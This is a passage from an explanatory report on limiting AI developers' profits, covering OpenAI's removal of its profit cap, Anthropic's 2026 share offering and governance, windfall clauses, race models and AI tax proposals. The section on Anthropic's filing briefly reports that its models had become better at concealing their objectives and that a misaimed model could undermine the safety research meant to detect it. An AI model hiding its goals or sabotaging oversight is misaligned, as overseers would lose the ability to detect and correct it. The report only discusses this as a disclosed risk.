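| $372 billion | $97 billion | $97 billion |
| $500 billion | $225 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $725 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The shares in the October 2025 deal implied a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. At that value, the nonprofit seems to have given up $95 billion.

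Several simplifications make this figure too high. The first 20 percent increase, due in 2025, would have raised *C* to $330 billion and the break-even point to $446 billion. If the company was worth $500 billion, the nonprofit's loss would then fall to $40 billion, and any claims of the investors who joined in 2024 and 2025 would reduce it further. The comparison also assumes that OpenAI would have been worth as much with the cap as without it, although its newest investors had made their funding conditional on removing the cap. If the company had been worth only $350 billion with the cap, the nonprofit would have received $20 billion under the old terms.

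The Foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI shrinks whenever the company issues new shares to others. By May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion and the Foundation's stake almost $200 billion, or about 23 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the money arrives all at once, which matters most if OpenAI is hugely successful. The Foundation's right to more shares is a *warrant* that applies if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the company issued no new shares, it would then be worth over $5 trillion. At that value, according to the table, the old terms would have paid the nonprofit $3.4 trillion more. But if OpenAI had made investors wait the whole 15 years, their $330 billion would have grown by 20 percent a year to about $5.1 trillion, leaving the nonprofit little or nothing. If OpenAI had paid them off within a few years, the nonprofit would have owned nearly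 all the value created after that.

The warrant raises the break-even point. If it added 10 percentage points to the Foundation's 26, for example, the old terms would be better for the Foundation only above *C*/0.64, or about 1.56*C*. Even then, the Foundation would receive much less under the new terms than under the old ones if OpenAI settled its capped claims early and went on to earn trillions, which is the outcome the cap was designed for.

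Before the exchange, the nonprofit was entitled to whatever remained after investors reached their caps, which gave it a financial reason to gamble on an enormous success. The Foundation now gains or loses with every change in the company's value, like any other shareholder, so it has less reason to gamble but more reason to avoid costly delays.

### Critics and defenders

Schizer objected that the nonprofit had already accepted too little in 2023, when its capped claim was only about 2 percent of the total and Microsoft's was 15 times as large. He argued that a charity must not create value that "makes other people rich but doesn't sufficiently fund the nonprofit". Nadella replied that Microsoft could have ended up with nothing and had spent much more than its $13 billion to support OpenAI's work. He testified that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk", according to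 Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

Taylor argued that the new structure could attract a wider range of investors and so make the mission more likely to succeed. The Foundation also has money it can use now, or at least shares it can sell, instead of a claim that might never pay out. It plans to spend an initial $25 billion on health research and protecting society from the risks of AI.

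Critics doubt that a rich foundation can replace a laboratory with a public mission. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, pointed out that the Foundation does not develop AGI itself, and said it has no expertise in AI safety. Nadella knew of no one who worked for it full-time before March 2026. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen objected to the May 2025 plan because he thought that the nonprofit's control had already failed, and that since 2023 OpenAI had been readier than Microsoft or Google to rush out risky products.

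Weissman's complaint is awkward for defenders of the cap, because those products came out while it was still in force.

### Musk's lawsuit and the delayed stock offering

Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and later started a competitor, xAI. He accused Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, according to Michigan Public (2026).

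Musk had said that OpenAI kept its promise to remain a nonprofit as long as it capped investors' profits. When asked about this again in his testimony, he answered, "It depends on how high the cap is", Fortune (2026) reported. The height matters because a company with a high enough cap is hard to distinguish from an ordinary one.

On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed his claims, as Fortune (2026) reported. Musk announced an appeal and said the only open question was "WHEN they did it", according to The Decoder (2026). The verdict left OpenAI's new structure in place without establishing whether the company had wronged the nonprofit or how high a cap on investor returns would be too high.

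OpenAI could now prepare to sell ordinary shares to the public. It took the first formal step in June 2026, when it filed confidentially with the US securities regulator (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In September Altman postponed the sale to 2027, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Public fears about AI safety were growing at the time (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Brockman said in November that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*), and in a December interview he called that year "most likely" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *OpenAI's 'leader in waiting' Greg Brockman on going public*). Postponing the share sale does not in itself delay any model.

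### Did the cap ever bind?

OpenAI removed the cap just as it was starting to matter. After the first 20 percent increase, Microsoft could have received at most about $110 billion under the old terms, plus an adjustment for inflation. The shares it got in October 2025 were worth around $135 billion. On paper, Microsoft's stake was therefore worth more without the cap, but OpenAI had not yet had to tell an investor that the money above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

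The cap affected the terms on which OpenAI could raise money in 2024, but investors responded by demanding its removal, and OpenAI agreed. Some might have invested more, or sooner, without the cap. Still, there is little sign that OpenAI was short of money, since it raised $13 billion from Microsoft alone while the cap was in force.

No known decision about pace, direction or care can be traced to the cap. OpenAI turned to commercial products because it needed computers, and the board dismissed Altman using powers it would have had without the cap. The 2019 agreements did prepare investors for a sacrifice. OpenAI said it would merge with a like-minded organization to avoid a dangerous race, even if its investors got nothing, but it has never done so. The cap may also have attracted employees who would not have joined an ordinary company, and they may have influenced OpenAI's research. If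 so, the cap would have helped steer development, though nobody has measured this effect.

Weiss offers policymakers two tests for structures like OpenAI's. They must make a company take seriously the risks it would otherwise neglect, and they must not deprive it of the money and talent it needs to develop useful technology. OpenAI's cap came close to failing the second test in 2024, and there is no evidence that it passed the first. Weiss advises officials to look past a company's formal rules and find out who holds power in practice, including those who supply money, computers or expertise. In 2023 that would have meant reading Microsoft's contracts as closely as the nonprofit's bylaws. Weiss would not require other AI companies to copy these structures, or assume that the public loses whenever a company abandons one.

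This advice may undervalue what the nonprofit's legal status achieved in 2025. Jennings and Bonta could demand conditions because a charity controlled OpenAI and the law made them responsible for protecting that charity. They would not have had this power over an ordinary startup, regardless of its investors' returns.

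## Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in 2026

Anthropic does not cap its investors' returns and instead relied on setting their expectations. In November 2026 it completed the largest initial public offering in history, making it the biggest test so far of whether a company can keep the freedom to pursue a mission without capping returns.

### What Anthropic told buyers

The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the company set its share price, described the directors' duty to balance profit against the mission. Buyers also could not expect dividends. Mowshowitz headed one part of his commentary on the October filing "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits".

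In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) counted about 94 pages of risk warnings in a filing of roughly 300. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might cause large-scale harm without human involvement. The models already write much of the company's code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a model with the wrong aims could undermine the research meant to detect it. Anthropic also said that its models had become better at concealing their objectives and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

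Nolan thought these might be the wildest disclosures any company had made before going public. Mowshowitz found them too mild. He thought Anthropic mentioned extinction only briefly and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, because it wanted to look as much like a normal company as possible.

Anthropic told buyers that its priorities were unusual, but it did not tell them to expect low returns, and the same filing gave them good reason to expect enormous profits. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. Mowshowitz says the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

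### Who decides

Anthropic has five classes of shares. Only two carry a financial stake, with or without a vote, and the other three exist to distribute power.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9 percent of the vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly suppliers and other business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
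| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1 percent of the vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing most of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | None |

Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Each stake is worth about $20 billion at the offering price. The founders have all promised to give away 80 percent of their stakes, and the single Class F share lets them do so without losing their voting majority. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote that share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders.

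The promise to give money away changes the founders' incentives less than it may seem. A founder who keeps 20 percent still has $4 billion, and one who cares about the causes receiving the other $16 billion has reason to want that sum to grow too. Anthropic has also put about 5 percent of the company, worth some $70 billion at the offering price, into a Public Benefit Fund, whose value also rises with the share price. Unlike OpenAI's foundation, the trustees gain nothing from a higher share price, because the Class T share pays them nothing.

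The trust's majority on the board is less secure than the cover of the filing suggests. Ortutay explains that the trust elects three of the seven directors, and shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, who may have the deciding vote, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The founders will probably control the committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that one of them, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on it.

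Suppose the three directors elected by the trust want to delay a model for more testing, and the three elected by the founders want to release it. The seventh director decides. If that director votes for release, the trust needs the committee's permission to choose someone else. But the founders can't fill the seat with anyone the trust hasn't nominated. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with the company would have to go to the trouble of removing directors and might not be able to remove a majority.

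The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). They can advise the company, and *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) mentions a right to advance notice of certain major decisions, but neither power would let them stop a product.

The founders can also overrule the trust if the employees support them, according to Mowshowitz. Many employees own shares, so a delay that lowered the share price would cost them money too. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had earlier argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and complained that Anthropic had not published the details. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found nothing in the company charter in force in early October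 that allowed the trust to be overridden. The charter allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary one only if the trust agreed. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

The founders' special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in their joint company. The board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so an impatient investor could not replace all the directors in one election. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, but he thinks it is suited to good governance rather than to AI safety. The trust's four current members are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

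These arrangements protect managers from shareholders much more than the warnings do. As at Google after 2004, buyers who lose patience can sell their shares but can't vote the managers out. They can't easily sell the company to a higher bidder either. Gadinis cited Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example of a sale that the public benefit form is meant to let directors refuse. At Anthropic, the founders' votes would hinder most bidders before the directors had to consider an offer.

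### Record demand

Investors bought the shares despite the warnings. On November 17 Anthropic planned to offer 825 million shares for $70 to $78 each. A day later it offered 980 million at $83. Those shares alone brought in $81.3 billion, more than the record $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The banks running the sale then used their right to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to about $93.5 billion. Of that, $2 billion went to a few existing shareholders for shares they sold, and the rest went to Anthropic. The company also sold $26 billion of nonvoting Class N shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees and expenses, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic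 After the IPO*.

OpenAI's investors had made some of their money conditional on the removal of its profit cap. Anthropic's buyers paid a higher price than the company had first asked, even though they got almost no votes and the company had a duty to balance their interests with the public's. Investors evidently accept a warning much more readily than a cap, perhaps because they keep all the profit if the company never acts on the warning.

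### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Anthropic's contracts bind it even if its shareholders are patient. By early November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computers and data centers, according to Rijo. About $121.3 billion of that was for Google's cloud services. The payments run over roughly the next two decades. Together they equal about 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's rate of about $68 billion a year.

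Fixed payments make a delay more expensive. Suppose Anthropic owes suppliers $45 billion a year, which is the total spread evenly over 20 years, and has other costs of $15 billion. With revenue of $68 billion, it makes a profit of $8 billion. If it holds back a product for safety reasons and loses $10 billion in sales, it makes a loss of $2 billion. If it could return computers in proportion to the lost sales, it would still make a profit of about $4.6 billion.

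Long contracts therefore push managers to seek profit, much as Grossman and Hart thought heavy debt would. Patient shareholders don't remove this pressure, because the company must pay its suppliers on the agreed dates whatever its prospectus warned investors about.

Anthropic could keep more freedom to slow down by renting computers for shorter periods, but that costs more. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it described as significantly more expensive than its multi-year contracts, and on $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. A developer has to pay for the freedom to slow down in advance, and Anthropic has mostly chosen the cheaper long contracts.

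The share sale eases the pressure for a while. It raises Anthropic's funds from $131 billion to almost $250 billion, which would cover the payments in the example for more than five years without any revenue. But the real payments won't be spread evenly, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need still more computers. The money gives the company time to be careful only if it isn't committed to faster growth.

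Several suppliers now stand to benefit from that growth in more than one way. Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment, has offered to help finance the payments, and bought about $1 billion of its shares, according to Zinner. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, and the further financing Anthropic can request from it fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. Their new shares carry no votes, but Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023 either, and its offer to hire OpenAI's staff still helped bring Sam Altman back.

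### Decisions that tested the warning

Anthropic's clearest promise to make sacrifices for safety was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing more dangerous models. From 2023 the policy committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its firm commitment to pause even if other developers did not. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

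Anthropic made this change nine months before the public could buy its shares, so pressure from the stock market can't have been the direct cause. Its stated reason was competition, which would have existed however patient its own investors were. The change also made the later warning to shareholders less costly, because a promise to pause could have forced the company to give up a great deal of revenue at a time it didn't choose. It can now decide whether to pause when the moment comes.

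In its November amendment, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress. Rijo explains that meeting that definition would trigger extra safety rules. Those rules would test the company's priorities better than any disclosure, especially if they delayed the self-improving AI its business plan depends on.

Anthropic has accepted some commercial losses to limit how customers use its models. It would not agree to let the US military use them for all lawful purposes, because those could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could also lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere,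 but it held its position. This is a way of steering the technology's direction, because it concerns what the technology is for. Investors still backed the company in May, when it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion with the dispute unresolved.

The Mythos model is a more ambiguous case. In April 2026 Anthropic released it only to selected organizations, because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and those organizations needed time to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic gave up sales by doing this, but it may not have lost much. Computing power was so scarce that the company was soon paying high prices for short-term capacity, and a reputation for caution can attract business customers. Anthropic could also still use Mythos and train its successors, so the decision showed care in releasing a model but didn't necessarily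 slow development.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is not willing to slow development before its rivals do, and the only step it will take first is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for legislation that would bind its rivals too. Anthropic has therefore not asked shareholders to accept slowing down alone, the largest sacrifice its mission could require.

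Critics therefore doubt how much the warning is worth. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that people inside Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" might sincerely believe they were helping humanity without asking the right questions about what public benefit means. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that before ringing the opening bell on the first day of trading, Amodei insisted that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start.

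Gadinis saw one advantage in the sale, which is that a public company has to report its finances and answer investors' questions. He thought this openness could be as powerful an incentive as the trust. It would help outsiders notice if Anthropic abandoned a safety commitment, though investors may ask more often about revenue.

### What the share price can reveal

Anthropic's shares rose 17 percent on their first day of trading, even though the main US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The next day the shares fell to nearly $83 before closing at $88.91. Buyers had the same prospectus on both days, so the price changes are weak evidence of whether they believed it.

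The price itself doesn't settle the question either. Let *V* be what a share would be worth if Anthropic cared only about profit, *p* the chance that it makes a large sacrifice for its mission, and *s* the fraction of the value that the sacrifice would destroy. A buyer should then pay

*V*(1 − *ps*).

The $83 share price does not show whether buyers took the warning into account. A buyer who ignored it and thought the company was worth $83 a share would pay that price, but so would a buyer who thought the shares would be worth about $111 without the mission and saw an even chance that the mission would halve their value. The sale also covered only about 6 percent of the company, so a fairly small group of enthusiastic investors could have set the price.

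We would learn more from the market's reaction to an actual sacrifice. If Anthropic announced one that destroyed half its value, the buyer who ignored the warning would expect the price to fall by half, from $83 to $41.50. The buyer who took it seriously would expect a fall of a third, to about $55, because the $83 already allowed for some of the loss. To tell the two cases apart, we would need an independent estimate of how much value the decision destroyed, and a way to separate its effect on the price from that of other AI news that day.

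Share prices are even weaker evidence of whether buyers believed the warning of extinction. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. An investor who agrees with him might still pay the full price, because every other investment would also be worthless if humanity were destroyed.

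## Proposals to limit AI developers' profits by pledge or by law

OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves how much to promise the public. Other people have proposed profit limits for the whole industry, either by a shared pledge or by law. Most of these proposals are meant to share the money from AI, but some supporters hope they will also make developers slower or more careful.

### The windfall clause

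A windfall clause is a developer's advance promise to give away part of any enormous profits. O'Keefe and colleagues sketched a schedule for these contributions that works like income tax brackets.

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | None |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent |
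| Above 10 percent | 50 percent |

In their example, a firm makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world's output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the rest, for a total of $488 billion, or a little under 10 percent of its profit. If world output is $120 trillion today, payments would begin at a yearly profit of $120 billion, which is well above Anthropic's yearly revenue.

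The Windfall Clause is mainly meant to share the profits from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted it to support people who lose their work to AI and to keep wealth and power from collecting in a few companies. They also hoped it would steer innovation away from public harm by making developers bear some of the cost of that harm. But the payment depends on profit rather than harm, so two firms that each made $5 trillion in profit would owe the same $488 billion, even if only one had spent an extra year on testing.

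The pledge has a low expected cost if a firm makes it early. O'Keefe and colleagues supposed that a firm in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of earning enough by 2060 to owe $488 billion every year. They put the expected cost at about $650 million in 2019, some 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave away in 2015. They answered the objection that the pledge would discourage innovation by arguing that profits this unlikely hardly affect a firm's decisions today. The same reasoning implies that the pledge would do little to make a firm more careful today.

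A firm that did reach such profits would have a strong reason to avoid paying. In comments from 2020, later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI researcher Jan Leike pointed out that a firm making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to avoid paying for that year alone. His figure fits a clause that takes everything above $1 trillion. Under the brackets in the table, with 2060's output, the firm would owe about $1.7 trillion, which would still justify very large legal fees. Even if a court sided with the public, the law may offer no satisfactory remedy when a developer breaks the promise, according to *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*.

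O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the pledge cover all of a firm's subsidiaries and count the sale price of any AI business the firm sells as profit. The firm could also agree to pay the legal costs of whoever receives the money, and to give them access to any AI that would help the firm in court. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that these measures might not restrain a firm rich enough to undermine the legal system.

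Investors might also prefer a rival that had not signed. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues would let a firm pay in shares and give new investors a claim on the profits that ranks ahead of the pledge. This creates a loophole, because a company could shrink the share of profit it gives away by issuing new shares. If the pledge takes half the profit belonging to a company's first 100 shares, and the company later issues 900 exempt ones, it gives away only 5 percent of its total profit.

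### Could a pledge make a race safer?

Bova and colleagues found a way for the pledge to affect safety directly. In their model, several developers race to build a transformative AI. Each has a capability, which reflects its talent and money, and chooses a safety level, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety takes time, so a developer's speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest one wins. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Otherwise the winner gets a prize worth 1, and the losers get something too, because they would rather see a rival win safely than have a disaster.

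Suppose there are two developers, the leader's capability is 0.2 higher, and each values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − 0.2, and its expected prize is then about *s* − 0.2. If it stays behind, it can expect 0.5*s*. It stays behind only if

*s* − 0.2 ≤ 0.5*s*, or *s* ≤ 0.4.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If it took any more care, the follower would cut its own safety and win.

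Suppose both developers pledge part of the prize to causes they like, and each values a donated dollar at 60 cents, whichever of them gives it. Winning is then worth less than it would be without the pledges, and losing is worth slightly more, because the loser prefers the winner's donations to the winner's profits. This makes the follower less tempted to overtake, so the leader can develop the technology more safely.

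| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Expected value to the leader | Expected value to the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 percent | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10 percent | 57 percent | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 50 percent | 36 percent | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 71 percent | None | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| All of it | None | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both developers gain from the pledge, because keeping part of a prize is worth more to them than a claim to all of a prize that will probably be lost. But the brackets that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched take only about 10 percent of a $5 trillion profit, which in this example lowers the risk by just 3 percentage points, and removing the risk would require a pledge of 71 percent.

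Bova and colleagues also asked when developers would agree to a pledge before knowing who was ahead. In their standard example with two developers, the average risk of disaster is about 23 percent, and both gain from pledging the entire prize if they value a donated dollar at 60 cents or more. With five developers, the risk rises to about 45 percent, and they gain even if they value a donated dollar at only 33 cents. Developers thus have the most reason to sign when the race is most dangerous. However, a leader so far ahead that it can take full care without being overtaken would lose money by signing, though in the model such a leader poses no danger.

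The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so one refusal, at home or abroad, would stop it. In the model, all the developers also expect to lose everything in a disaster, but a developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated has less to gain from a safer race. And the winner has to pay after the race, when it no longer needs its rivals to be careful.

Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, disputes another assumption, that the losers would value the winner's donations. Profits normally go to a broad group of shareholders. If the clause lets the winning chief executive decide where the donations go, that person would control a huge fund for favorite causes, including political ones. Rivals who hate those causes would then have more reason to win. In the two-developer example, suppose the pledge covers half the prize, the leader values the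 donations it directs as much as money it keeps, and the follower values the leader's donations at 30 cents on the dollar. The chance of disaster then rises from 60 to 67 percent.

One reader replied to Larks that the original proposals send the money to a trust outside the developer's control. Larks answered that no firm had set up such a trust and that a firm's managers would have a lot of influence over its design. Larks proposed that all the firms name the same beneficiaries in advance. The Windfall Trust, which Anna Yelizarova presents in Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, could be one such beneficiary. It would hold the money for all of humanity and start by paying an income to the poorest.

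### Promises without a threshold

In *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, AABoyles (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict whether one would by 2025. No major AI company had made the pledge by then. O'Keefe and colleagues had warned that it would become harder to obtain as large profits came closer. If a firm had a 10 percent chance of owing the same $488 billion a year starting about ten years from now, the expected cost today would be roughly $200 billion, about 300 times their estimate for 2019.

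Developers have since made a different kind of promise by pledging shares. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund receives its shares even if profits never become enormous. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the fund might give to nonprofits or pay money to "specific populations", but not to political campaigns or lobbyists. Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but found it too abstract to judge. Elon Musk has pledged SpaceX shares to children across America, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge* (2026).

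In the model, Anthropic's gift of 5 percent of its shares would do little to make the race less intense. The gift also gives the fund's beneficiaries a small financial interest in the company winning.

### Capping extreme profits by law

A government could impose a cap without developers' agreement by taxing away profits above a very high level, and could use the money for a basic income. Some supporters also want the cap to discourage companies from gambling on an AI that would make them extremely rich. They would set the level above what any normal company expects to earn, to spare ordinary businesses.

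Unless the law applied only to AI, it would be hard to set a profit cap low enough to worry investors in AI developers without also reaching companies that have nothing to do with transformative AI. Suppose the cap is 1 percent of world output, or $1.2 trillion a year. A company that earned that much every year would be worth $12 trillion to investors who want a 10 percent return. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its offering price, so its new shareholders could multiply their money by eight before the cap cost them anything.

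A stricter version would tax all profits from AI at 80 percent or more and spend some of the money on nonprofit safety research. Its effect would depend on how quickly companies could deduct the cost of their computers. If a profitable developer could immediately deduct $1 billion spent on computers, an 80 percent tax would reduce the cost to its owners to $200 million. The tax would also take 80 percent of the later profit, so the owners' percentage return would be the same as without the tax, and they would have no new reason to buy less. Managers who care mostly about being first would get the computers at a fifth of the price. If the developer had to spread the deduction over many years, the tax would discourage the purchase.

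The usual objection to limiting profits by law is that a developer could move its headquarters or its profits to a country with lower taxes, and that foreign rivals would be unaffected. Supporters hope other countries would copy the law. A tax on sales to a country's own customers would be harder to escape because it applies wherever the seller is based, but companies that make no profit would also have to pay it.

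The philosopher Nick Bostrom mentions a milder tax in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a paper on leaving AI development in the hands of investors. A government could, for example, add 10 percentage points to the tax rate on incomes above $1 trillion. This would raise money if AI development were extremely successful, while leaving investors most of their incentive to pursue that success.

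### AI developers as public utilities

Sam Altman has said he sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water" (quoted in Sitaraman 2026, *AI as a Public Utility*). Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, points out that American law has treated businesses as different as railways, banks and grain elevators as utilities. Utilities usually sell a service that other activities depend on, in a market where competition works badly, perhaps because one network can serve everybody or because customers find it hard to switch.

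By these criteria, cloud computing looks like the strongest candidate in the AI industry. Many businesses depend on it, data centers cost a great deal to build, and moving to another provider can be difficult. Chips fit less well because they are goods, which buyers can resell. The most advanced models are a service that other companies build on, but customers can choose among several close rivals. Consumer products made with those models fit worst because they are often the end use.

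Utility regulation does not have to limit profit. One of its traditional aims is to stop a company from favoring some customers over others, so a regulator might require only that a cloud provider offer every AI developer the same terms. Sitaraman also lists aims such as building large-scale infrastructure and speeding an industry's development. Using utility law to slow AI down would conflict with those aims.

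A regulator that limited a leading AI developer's return, as American commissions did with Bell, would first have to decide what belonged in the rate base, the capital on which the developer may earn a profit. Anthropic gets much of its computing power through long contracts with suppliers. If the regulator treated those payments as operating costs, customers would cover them but the owners would earn no profit on them, so the company would have a reason to buy computers instead. Its trained models would be even harder to value. The regulator could value them at what the company spent on training, but they might be worth far more. It could also base their value on what they earn, but that depends on the prices the regulator is trying to set.

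Computers lose their value much faster than telephone cables. Suppose a developer buys $100 billion of computers that last five years, the permitted return is 10 percent and the cost of capital is 8 percent. The regulator subtracts a fifth of the cost from the rate base each year. The owners gain $2 billion above the cost of capital in the first year, $400 million in the fifth, and $6 billion in total. The same investment in cables that last 25 years would bring them $26 billion. To maintain its permitted profit, the developer would have to keep buying computers.

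If better chips made those computers worthless after three years, $40 billion of their cost would still be in the rate base. The regulator would have to make customers pay for useless machines or make investors take the loss. Investors who expected the loss would want a higher permitted return from the start.

As long as the permitted return stayed above the cost of capital, this kind of regulation would tend to speed up the building of computing centers, for the reason Averch and Johnson gave. But that assumes customers can't leave. While they can, competition may hold a developer's profit below the limit, and the limit then has no effect. A regulator that wanted fewer computing centers could set the return below 8 percent and drive investors away, but it would have more control if it could refuse permission to build, as the Interstate Commerce Commission refused the new line across Pennsylvania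 in 1932.

### Taxes on profits, tokens and electricity

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists options that range from a fee on data centers' water to a tax on robots. Their purposes include raising money, discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, and checking the power of large companies. One option, a windfall profits tax, would currently raise nothing from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI because, according to Ramzanali, none of them is profitable. It could raise money from the companies that sell them computing, such as Nvidia and Microsoft.

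American tax law currently encourages building. Ramzanali's examples include early write-offs for equipment and state tax exemptions for data centers. Congress also used early write-offs in 1940 to get more factories built. Ending today's write-offs would make computers more expensive for any company that uses them, even if its profits were far below a windfall.

Several politicians want taxes that apply even to companies making losses. According to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed one on the energy that data centers use, and Representative Greg Casar one on tokens, the small units of data that a model processes. A 10 percent tax on $1 billion of electricity would cost a developer $100 million whether or not it made a profit. Warren wants to spend the money on health care and jobs. *Data Taxation*, by contrast,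 proposes a tax on training data to steer development, by making general-purpose models very expensive to develop without affecting narrower, useful ones.

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, made the main argument against all such taxes when he told Roll Call that development "goes elsewhere" and that he would rather have the decisions made in America than in China. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has defended higher taxes as an answer to extreme inequality, and told billionaires that they should support a good version or get one "designed by a mob". His argument supports sharing the money but doesn't address Rounds's worry about pace.

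### Half the shares

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the largest AI companies. As PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) explains, his bill would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent, paid in stock, on any company with $200 million in yearly AI sales. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business. The shares would go into a fund run by seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value a year, partly to individual Americans. Sanders estimated the fund would be worth $7 trillion, so the yearly payments would come to $350 billion, or about $1,000 a person.

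Sanders justifies the tax by arguing that the public should share in AI because it is built on humanity's collective knowledge. The tax would probably have little effect on the pace of established companies if investors believed it would happen only once. Existing shareholders would lose half their stake, but anyone who bought shares afterwards would pay a price that already reflected the public's half. Backers of a new company would be more cautious. Once the company reached $200 million in sales, a stake that would have been worth $100 million would be worth $50 million, so some projects would no longer be worth the risk.

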